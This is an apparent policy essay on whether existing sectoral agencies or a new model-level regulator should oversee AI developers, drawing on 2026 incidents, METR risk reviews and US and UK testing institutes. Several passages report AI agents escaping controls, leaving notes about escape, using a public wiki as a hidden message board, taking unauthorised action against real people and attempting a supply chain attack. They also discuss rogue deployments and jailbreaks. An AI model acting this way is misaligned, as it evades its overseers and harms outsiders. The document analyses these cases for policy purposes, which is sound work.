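The incidents support an important part of premise 4, whatever we call them. Models harmed outsiders during testing, so the harm could not be traced to any customer's use of a product. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face belongs to an industry with its own federal regulator, so there was no obvious agency to take charge.

Authorities with broader powers did respond. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. By November, Nguyen and colleagues could list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several individual states.

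The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, Constantin notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Formal investigations could still begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, Stanciuc reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

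So a developer that loses track of its models is still subject to the law. But these inquiries came after the harm and relied heavily on what the companies disclosed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

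That search was thorough, and no government agency could have carried it out without the company's records. OpenAI seems to have been slower to disclose a separate incident, in which its agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the company apparently knew about this many months before the public did.

### How likely the risk is, and how near

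The International AI Safety Report found in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for the loss of control it describes, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely this was. The report also warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. Because it mostly reviews published research, it contained little about models that companies were using privately.

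Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR asked whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents were able to do, whether they might attempt it and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected that within months agents could make such a deployment substantially harder to shut down.

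This is the most direct evidence on internal deployment across the industry, but the companies had considerable influence over it. Any of them could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and the public would not have known. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither central to its assessment nor solidly defensible. It did so partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

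In October METR reviewed Anthropic's case that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its July models was unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

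The review relied only on the internal version of the report, so it could assess Anthropic's reasoning but not test the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited abilities, that conclusion will not hold for much more capable models. It therefore has to be checked again for every generation, including models the company never releases.

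A second METR review, in November, dealt with AI that automates research, as in the example above. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had much more access this time, but outsiders could not check most of what it saw. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence to avoid helping other developers.

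Six months earlier, in May, METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict on the same subject. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Evidence that appeared after the model's release persuaded METR, which would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how people used the model and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

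It is reasonable to conclude that the models of mid-2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way. It is much less certain how long that will remain true. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the tests. A government agency would have the same difficulty, because legal authority would let it demand evidence but would not help officials interpret it.

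Authority would still change who decides what outsiders can see. In September Amodei compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and in October Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges is too dismissive of what METR has found, but right about the difference, since a bank cannot end its supervision when it dislikes the findings.

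### The case that organisations already keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor take a different view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a system's capabilities from the power people give it. They argue that an organisation will not hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important work. The organisation can also use methods that engineers have relied on for decades, such as restricted access, monitoring, auditing and automatic shutdowns. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a very speculative risk, and want sector-specific rules where competition tempts companies to neglect safety.

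Self-driving cars fit this account quite well. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year. The regulator could act without understanding the software's objectives because it knew what the car had done and controlled access to the roads.

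The incidents of 2026 also support the sceptics. Anthropic's models reached other organisations because someone had misconfigured a network, which competent security staff know how to prevent. A developer also has its own reasons to keep control, since it would be among the first victims of a system that damaged its code or stole its secrets.

This view doesn't account for AI companies, which also deploy AI but have no regulator comparable to the Department of Motor Vehicles. If an AI company gives a model too much freedom in the company's own research, no regulator can suspend its permit. The assumption that adoption will be slow and careful is also weakest here, because developers understand the technology, compete intensely and can put a new model to work on the day it finishes training.

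Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about safety, including that it often depends more on the systems and processes around a model than on the model itself. But for the most widely used AI systems, they expect the leading developers to control many of those processes. On that reasoning, focusing on what surrounds the model still means focusing on the developer.

Narayanan and Kapoor can still answer that companies need better security rather than a regulator. That might be enough if companies reliably maintained it, but two of the leading developers failed to contain their models in the same year. If ordinary safeguards are sufficient, requiring developers to use them would burden them little. Someone would then have to check that developers comply, and no US federal agency clearly has the power to do so before an accident.

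## The objection that harm happens in particular sectors

Critics of premise 5 can accept that no American agency has clear power to make a developer repair a model before an accident, and still think that existing agencies cover most of the danger, because harm happens in particular sectors. When a bank refuses someone a loan, a hospital gives a patient the wrong drug, or a fraudster empties a pensioner's account, a regulator already has power over an organisation involved. Similarly, a fire inspector has no authority over match factories but can require fire doors and sprinklers, which protect a building whatever starts the fire.

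This objection is serious because premise 5 is about risks. Showing that agencies cannot give orders to OpenAI does not prove that anyone is unprotected, since an agency may be able to stop the harm at a later stage.

### What a model does not know about its user

Narayanan and Kapoor made the most careful version of this case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their argument about misuse has four steps and a conclusion.

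1. *Whether an output does harm usually depends on how someone uses it.*
2. *The model usually lacks that information.* An attacker can leave out of a request anything that would give the purpose away.
3. *A model that has to decide anyway will make mistakes in both directions.* It will help some attackers and refuse many harmless requests.
4. *More of the missing context is available where the attacker uses the output.* Narayanan and Kapoor leave this mostly implicit, but the conclusion needs it.

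*Defences against misuse should therefore mostly be outside the model.*

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster uses a deceptive message to make someone reveal a password or install malicious software. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email may contain only a reminder of a close deadline and a request to open an attachment, which an honest colleague might also write. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page behind a link, which the model is never given. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. But an email provider can scan the attachment and check the link against a list of known malicious sites, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

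Making models truthful would not solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some harms do not depend on context. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to make them whoever is asking. They put the copying of memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They originally also listed sexual images of adults who had not consented, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether someone has consented. They added that many developers block all nude images anyway, and that this is a worthwhile trade-off,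 whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. Whether a safeguard belongs in the model therefore depends on how much legitimate use it would block, as well as on whether the model has enough context to identify harm.

Their argument is mainly about misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. They also say it makes sense to study the model itself when people rely too much on its legal or medical advice.

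### Measuring what a model adds

Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to judge models by marginal risk. They helped write a framework for estimating it that accounts for existing defences.

A hypothetical example shows why those defences matter. Suppose a gang sends a million phishing emails a month, 2% of them get past the filters, and one in a thousand recipients of those is fooled. That makes 20 victims a month. If a language model makes the emails twice as persuasive, there will be 40. If email providers then improve their filters so that only 1% get through, the number falls back to 20 without any change to the model.

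Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators applied the framework to models with public weights and found a low marginal risk from automating the search for software flaws, but a substantial one from sexual images made without consent. The software finding is more than two years old and predates the advance in writing exploits that Epoch AI found in Mythos Preview. Estimates of marginal risk therefore need repeating as models improve.

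Assessments of how much risk a new model adds also depend heavily on which model it is compared with. Reflection, for example, compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, which was already available. If every developer compares its new model with a rival's latest one, each release can look almost harmless while the total risk grows. If each release raised the total risk by 5%, fifteen releases would more than double it.

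Someone also has to do the measuring, preferably before release. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside parties to lead this work and to treat it as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They point out that a developer has little reason to search hard for a misuse it cannot prevent, because if it found one, it would be knowingly releasing a dangerous tool. This is a good argument for independent testing, but it is hard to reconcile with relying on existing agencies, since no US agency clearly has the power to make a developer give testers access.

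### The case for regulating use

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, supporters of use-based regulation say it leaves developers free to experiment without waiting for licences. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) compares AI to a hammer in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers, but it has no separate regime for making hammers. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard making a similar point about web browsers, calculators and word processors. Howard adds that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for every misuse, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could make them.

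Ion Stoica, a computer scientist who co-founded Databricks and several other technology companies, compares AI to people. *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) argues that everyone is capable of crime, yet under the law people are held responsible only after they act. It also argues that a test before release would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not yet exist. Stoica would keep such tests as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of what AI systems do in use. Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure, and companies that monitored their systems in good faith and reported incidents would have some legal protection. Anything illegal for a person would stay illegal when someone did it with AI, and regulation would go no further.

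Stoica and a16z both have a financial interest in light rules for developers. Their strongest point is that tests before release are bound to miss things, and few supporters of a model-level regulator would deny it. Their analogies are weaker. Stoica says society regulates human activities such as driving and practising medicine well, but people have to demonstrate competence before doing either. The prospect of prison may also deter a would-be criminal, but the law may not reach an attacker in another country, and punishing the attacker does not repair the model. The hammer analogy cannot settle the question in advance, because governments do regulate how companies make and store explosives, and whether a model is more like a hammer or dynamite depends on its marginal risk.

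American states already follow much of this advice. The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed state AI bills in *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* and found that most do not regulate how developers build AI systems.

### Resilience

Punishing misuse does little for the victims, so the objection also needs an account of how society would withstand attacks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give part of one in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They favour many kinds of defence, including alignment, but call resilience the most neglected and want it to become central.

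In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, the response was to improve browsers and operating systems, test software automatically, install patches faster and pay people who reported flaws, not to restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

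Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to a dangerous model relies on a single chokepoint. Models with public weights are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government that wanted to keep a capability out of circulation would have to control more and more of what companies and researchers publish. They recall that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

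They propose instead to spend money on protecting the likely victims. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices would use AI to find their own weaknesses, and rewards for reporting flaws would cover much more than technology companies' products. For biological attacks, they recommend better screening of DNA orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

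April's events partly support the objection. Financial supervisors alerted banks to Mythos Preview within hours, and banks have money and security staff, which a village school lacks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such institutions are at real risk, that earlier transitions were painful, and that government action might have reduced the damage. They also say that the federal government has done little about resilience because it requires Congress, many agencies and local bodies to work together, and such coordination is not a known federal strength.

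That admission matters for premise 5, which is about what existing agencies can do. Much of the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan describe does not exist yet, and neither does a federal regulator for models. Both would need money and new laws, so a fair comparison would treat both as things the government has not yet done.

The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan say that voluntary testing before release is a fairly mild intervention and could give defenders time to prepare, but they oppose precautionary restrictions imposed by executive order on companies that are not directly responsible for the harm.

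### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe agrees with a number of their points but rejects their general rule, arguing that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the wider system or the setting where people use it. In O'Keefe's view, choosing among them takes skill and careful thought, and blanket statements that rule one out are unhelpful.

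Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded some of this through their exceptions, and they said that aligning models was not useless. The remaining disagreement is about how often work on the model is worthwhile. A safeguard can be useful without stopping every attacker. In July 2026, security researchers tested the safeguards of four frontier models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the researchers broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If developers could do nothing useful about misuse, there would be no reason to expect such a large difference.

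Part of the dispute comes from the word "model". The International Center for Law & Economics uses it for the core software, meaning the trained weights, and uses "system" for the whole product, including the interface and guardrails. By those definitions, a classifier that blocks requests, a log of a customer's questions and a check on the customer's identity are all outside the model. But the developer controls all three when people use the model through the developer's own app or API. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most defences belong outside the model, it does not follow that those defences are the responsibility of hospitals, banks and email providers. Their own proposal to require anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse would fall largely on developers.

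A developer can also obtain some of the missing context. Wybitul (2025) agrees that the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks and why, and proposes that providers verify users before answering such requests. Verification would not help much with phishing, since almost everyone has a legitimate reason to write an email. It is more promising for virology, where far fewer people need detailed answers and many work for a university or company that can vouch for them.

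Since 2024, AI agents have also made it possible for developers to see more of a crime. When a model writes a single email, its developer can see very little of a fraud. An agent that searches someone's social media, writes the message, takes over the account, copies the files and hides the traces is carrying out most of the crime, and a developer monitoring it could see those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor described almost exactly this sequence in 2024 as something testers should watch for. An attacker can still divide the work among several accounts or models so that each part looks innocent. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues for combining controls on training data, the model itself and the surrounding system, because each fails in characteristic ways when used alone.

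### Acting after the harm

Sectoral regulators often act only after someone has been hurt. California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, and American law began requiring proof of a new drug's safety before sale only in 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. But the FDA now reviews new drugs before they are sold, and aviation authorities certify aircraft before they carry passengers. These reviews work partly because regulators can test the product against its stated purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks.

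Waiting for harm can be reasonable if the first accident is limited and the regulator can learn from it, but it is much less reasonable if that accident could be a pandemic.

Lawsuits have a similar limitation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence, the general legal duty to take reasonable care, as the best main basis for suing the developers of foundation models. But Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society depends heavily on them to discover. A company that finds a danger and releases the model anyway has created evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact is inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, and wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers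 investigate properly. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed the same incentive not to investigate but drew a more modest conclusion.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Lawyers and economists have a principle that when several people could prevent the same harm, the duty to prevent it should fall on whoever can do so at the lowest cost, known as the least-cost avoider. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this principle in support of making hosts monitor misuse.

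Suppose 500 products use one model, and a jailbreak causes $10 million of harm a year, spread evenly among them. The developer could fix the model for $1 million. Each deployer could instead build its own filter for $50,000, but that would prevent only $20,000 of harm a year. Unless the filter lasts several years without expensive changes, a sensible deployer will not build it, and a regulator that compares costs and benefits may not ask for it. The flaw then remains, even though every deployer has the technical means to deal with it. This strengthens Ritchie's argument for asking the developer once, because a large enough difference in cost can leave people unprotected even where regulators have all the legal powers they need.

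With phishing, the principle favours acting through email providers and banks rather than the developer. To prevent it, the developer would have to stop its model from writing most business emails, and the fraudsters would move to another model. Email providers already scan every message. Banks can stop suspicious payments, and British banks have a strong reason to do so because, since October 2024, they have had to reimburse most victims whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost.

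Any calculation of who can prevent misuse most cheaply has to include the value of the harmless requests a safeguard would block, which can exceed the cost of the safeguard itself. The result can also change after release, because a developer may be the cheapest party to prevent misuse while the model is on its own servers but can do very little once the weights are public. For severe risks, it may be worth the expense of having several parties guard against the same failure, since each will miss some cases.

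### Four cases

Whether the objection succeeds in a given case depends on three questions: does the harm pass through a regulated organisation, can that organisation detect and stop it, and could society recover if it failed to do so? The table applies these questions to four cases under American law.

| Case | Regulated organisation involved? | Can it detect and stop the harm? | Could society recover? |
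|---|---|---|---|
| Biased lending | Yes, the lender | Usually | Yes |
| Phishing | Often, such as a bank or hospital | Often, but small organisations struggle | Usually |
| A pathogen made with a model's help | Sometimes, such as a DNA supplier | Sometimes | Perhaps not from the worst attacks |
| A misaligned system inside a developer | Not necessarily | Nobody outside may see it in time | Uncertain |

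The objection succeeds in the case of biased lending. Suppose a bank's AI assistant approves fewer applicants from one ethnic group than from another with similar incomes and debts. The bank can find the pattern in its applications, decisions and repayment records, which the model's developer normally does not have. American law forbids lenders to discriminate and requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit, and a supervisor can make the bank stop using the assistant and compensate the people it wrongly refused. Some lenders will not look for bias, and a supervisor may choose not to enforce the law, but a model-level regulator would be in a worse position to notice the bias.

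The objection also mostly succeeds for phishing. The best defences are at the email provider, the bank and the victim's employer, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Email providers have no regulator like a bank's, but they have strong commercial reasons to filter fraud. If a payment gets through, a bank can often refund it. The exception is a phishing email that begins a larger attack, for example by stealing the password of an engineer at a power company. Recovery then depends on how well the organisation has prepared, and the public utilities and hospitals that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about may not have prepared well.

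An attacker who wants to use a pathogen needs materials and a laboratory, which gives regulators several places to intervene, but DNA screening does not yet cover every supplier. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* asks what the backup plan is when a model's safeguards fail. Vaccines, hospital preparedness and DNA screening are good answers. But screening will sometimes fail too, and then a developer's refusal or its record of suspicious questions may be the only other barrier. Society might eventually recover from a pandemic started by an attack, but the deaths would be irreversible. The objection is right about where to spend money first, but it does not show that the developer needs no oversight.

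Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on misuse does not cover misaligned internal systems, but their *AI as Normal Technology* argues that organisations will keep such systems under control. If one does not, there may be no bank or hospital in a position to notice. METR expected in early 2026 that agents would soon be able to make a rogue deployment much harder to shut down, so the ability to shut down earlier models is poor evidence about the next one. The harm would begin in a particular sector, as the objection says, but that sector is AI development, which has no federal regulator.

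## The objection that a model-level agency would lack domain knowledge

If Congress created an agency to regulate AI development, most of its staff would presumably know much more about AI models than about medicine, banking or aircraft. Critics expect it to make bad decisions as a result. Whether they are right depends on what the agency has to decide, because different decisions need different kinds of knowledge.

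### Three kinds of knowledge

Knowledge of models covers how training shapes a model's behaviour, how to get its best performance in a test and how users get round its safeguards. Knowledge of a hazard covers how a particular danger works, such as how a virus replicates or how an intruder moves through a computer network. Knowledge of a sector covers how an industry works from day to day, such as who reads a hospital's alerts, how long a bank needs to repair its software and what a pilot does when an instrument fails. Knowledge of a hazard and knowledge of a sector don't always go together. A virologist, for example, may never have worked on a hospital ward.

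Suppose a hospital offers a chatbot that tells patients recovering at home from heart surgery whether a symptom is urgent. Of 10,000 patients who ask, 100 need to return to the hospital at once. One version misses 5 of them and sends back 2,000 people who are fine. Another misses 15 but needlessly sends back only 300. An expert in models can measure these error rates and test whether the chatbot changes its advice when a patient argues with it. But choosing between the versions takes knowledge of the hospital. If a nurse calls every patient the same day, most of the 15 will probably get help in time, while 2,000 needless visits could delay treatment for people having heart attacks. Without the calls, the first version might be safer.

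Testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge needs a different mix of expertise. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), brought together two years of the institute's testing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Such a test needs someone who can draw out the model's full ability and someone who knows enough virology to judge whether each protocol would work, but it does not need anyone who knows how a hospital organises its nurses.

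The table applies the three kinds of knowledge to the main tasks of a regulator.

| Task | Models | Hazard | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and running a test for a dangerous capability | Essential | Essential | Little needed |
| Checking a developer's safeguards and security | Essential | Some | Little needed |
| Approving an AI product for use in a hospital or aircraft | Some | Some | Essential |
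| Investigating an accident | Essential | Depends on the accident | Usually essential |
| Ordering a product withdrawn from one industry | Some | Some | Essential |
| Ordering a general-purpose model withdrawn | Essential | Essential | Essential, for every industry that relies on it |

### Misjudgement, duplication and conflicting orders

The objection is most convincing about the last four tasks. Software testers might be pleased with a tool that fails once in 10,000 uses, but aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. In finance, the danger may lie in how firms behave together, which a test of the model alone would not reveal. An assistant's advice to sell a falling asset may be good for one bank but could deepen a crash if fifty banks follow it on the same morning.

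A new agency could also duplicate work, since the maker of a diagnostic tool might have to send similar evidence to both the FDA and the model regulator. The two agencies would compete for the same small pool of experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource for an oversight body, and notes that this expertise is increasingly found in private companies.

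Two agencies with power over the same technology can also give incompatible orders. For example, a model regulator worried about poisoning might order a developer to make its model refuse questions about lethal doses. A hospital pharmacy might be using a product built on that model to catch dangerous prescriptions, and the FDA might have authorised the product on the understanding that it would answer those questions. The product's manufacturer could then no longer meet the FDA's conditions, although it had done nothing wrong. Anthropic made a milder version of this mistake when Fable 5's biology filters blocked mostly harmless requests. It could loosen the filters within two months because no regulator had ordered them, whereas an agency might take longer to admit an error.

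### How the American testing center borrows expertise

The United States and Britain already have government bodies that specialise in models, and their experience provides some evidence about whether such a body can obtain the domain knowledge it needs. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

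CAISI gets much of its knowledge of hazards from other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a taskforce that CAISI's predecessor founded in November 2024. Its first members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, and included the National Security Agency, ten national laboratories and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They lend specialists and equipment, help design tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. The subjects include hacking and nuclear, chemical and biological security.

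The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is particularly useful for questions about nuclear weapons, because a specialist may be unable to explain in public why an answer is dangerous.

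DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the center, illustrates how different organisations can supply different knowledge. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale contributed experience in building tests, while the government chose chemistry and contributed its understanding of the risks. Experts compiled 600 questions with both harmless and harmful applications, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

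The partnership began in February 2025, and its first published test came about twenty months later. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says the company could easily repeat the exercise in any subject the government cares about, but Scale has a commercial interest because it sells this kind of work. Even a good test of dangerous knowledge doesn't settle how much of it is dangerous. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. On 24 November the center published a draft guide on measuring uplift, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until 22 February.

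### Money and independence

CAISSI's main problems have more to do with funding than with a lack of domain knowledge. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and a loan spread over two years brought its funding to about $15 million, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027.

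The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer adds that the center appears to have tested Anthropic's model shortly before the export order, but its findings, which nobody was required to heed, seem to have had little influence on the decision.

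In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) quotes critics who fear that politics could alter or suppress the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money, and both views could turn out to be true.

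### Britain's larger institute

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. According to Transformer, that is almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff. In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

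With more money, the institute can hire more hazard specialists. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists experts in cybersecurity, biology and the social sciences among its recruits. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and, on crime, the Home Office and the police. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests of hacking skills, but it found that such tests often understate what a model can do. It therefore pairs hacking specialists with AI specialists to draw as much capability as possible out of a model. To study loss of control, its researchers have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Nuclear weapons are less prominent in its published plans, although it keeps the details of its work on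 dual-use science private.

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reported that the British institute had tested more than 30 leading models. While working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards, the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. The number of models it tested can't be compared directly with the American center's 40 evaluations, because one model may go through several evaluations. Developers' own reports allow a better comparison. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none.

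The AI Security Institute still has trouble hiring. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. It also reports that developers do not tell the institute how they train their best models. Experts in AI models can also make mistakes about them. The institute disclosed that, during one of its own hacking tests, AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack.

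Britain has chosen to set up another body for some biological work. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money, which will use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the defence laboratory and the medicines regulator. This suggests that even a well-funded institute for models does not have to employ every specialist the government needs.

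The two testing bodies, CAISI and its British counterpart, are good evidence that experts in models can get knowledge of severe hazards from other people. They are weaker evidence that such experts would make good regulators, because neither body can give orders. If either overestimates a danger, the developer is free to disagree.

### What sectoral agencies know about AI

The domain-knowledge objection rests on a comparison between a model-level agency and existing regulators, so it matters how well those regulators understand AI. The FDA has more experience than most, having authorised over 1,000 devices that use AI. Most of these devices have one narrow purpose, often analysing medical images, and reviewing them does little to prepare someone to test whether prompts can bypass a general-purpose model's safeguards.

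A regulator can know its industry well and still be poorly equipped to supervise the AI in it. In May 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the National Credit Union Administration's (NCUA) guidance on managing model risk was too limited in scope and detail. Unlike the main banking agencies, the NCUA also lacked the power to examine its institutions' technology suppliers. The audit covered the use of AI in financial services, so it does not show whether any of these agencies could assess a frontier model.

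Specialists also need access to the models they are meant to assess. CISA helps to protect power stations, water systems and other critical infrastructure from hackers, and it belonged to TRAINS from the beginning. Yet IFP reports that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after the model was announced, so an agency with the relevant knowledge of hazards and sectors could not examine the new threat for itself.

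There aren't enough AI specialists for every regulator to hire its own. Wallich, who manages a fellowship for AI safety researchers, points out in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that safety staff at public institutions do not increase as fast as private research. Thirty good testers spread over ten agencies would leave three in each, too few to run a demanding evaluation. A central team could lend all thirty to whichever agency needed them. Sharing staff this way partly answers the complaint about duplication, but only if the central team treats helping other agencies as part of its job.

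### Where the division of labour breaks down

Supporters of a model-level agency can reply that it needs to understand only a few severe hazards and can leave clinical, financial and engineering questions to the regulators who already handle them. Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher on the ethics of technology, took a similar position in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, recorded on openparliament.ca. Mittelstadt could imagine either a general or a sectoral regulator working, given enough expertise and resources, but thought sectoral regulators made the most sense for issues specific to particular types of AI.

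This reply works well for testing. An agency can test whether a model helps novices recreate a virus while the FDA judges the chatbot for heart patients, since neither task requires the knowledge needed for the other. Existing health and banking regulators would also need outside help to run the virus test, so the objection gives no reason to prefer them for that job.

The division is harder to maintain once the agency orders a remedy. A new filter against biological weapons can block a vaccine researcher's work, and retraining a model can change how a triage tool ranks patients. Withdrawing a model affects everyone who has built something on it. In June, a government worried about hacking ended up cutting off every Fable 5 customer, whatever they used the model for. Weighing a remedy like that against the danger requires asking how hospitals, banks and other customers would cope.

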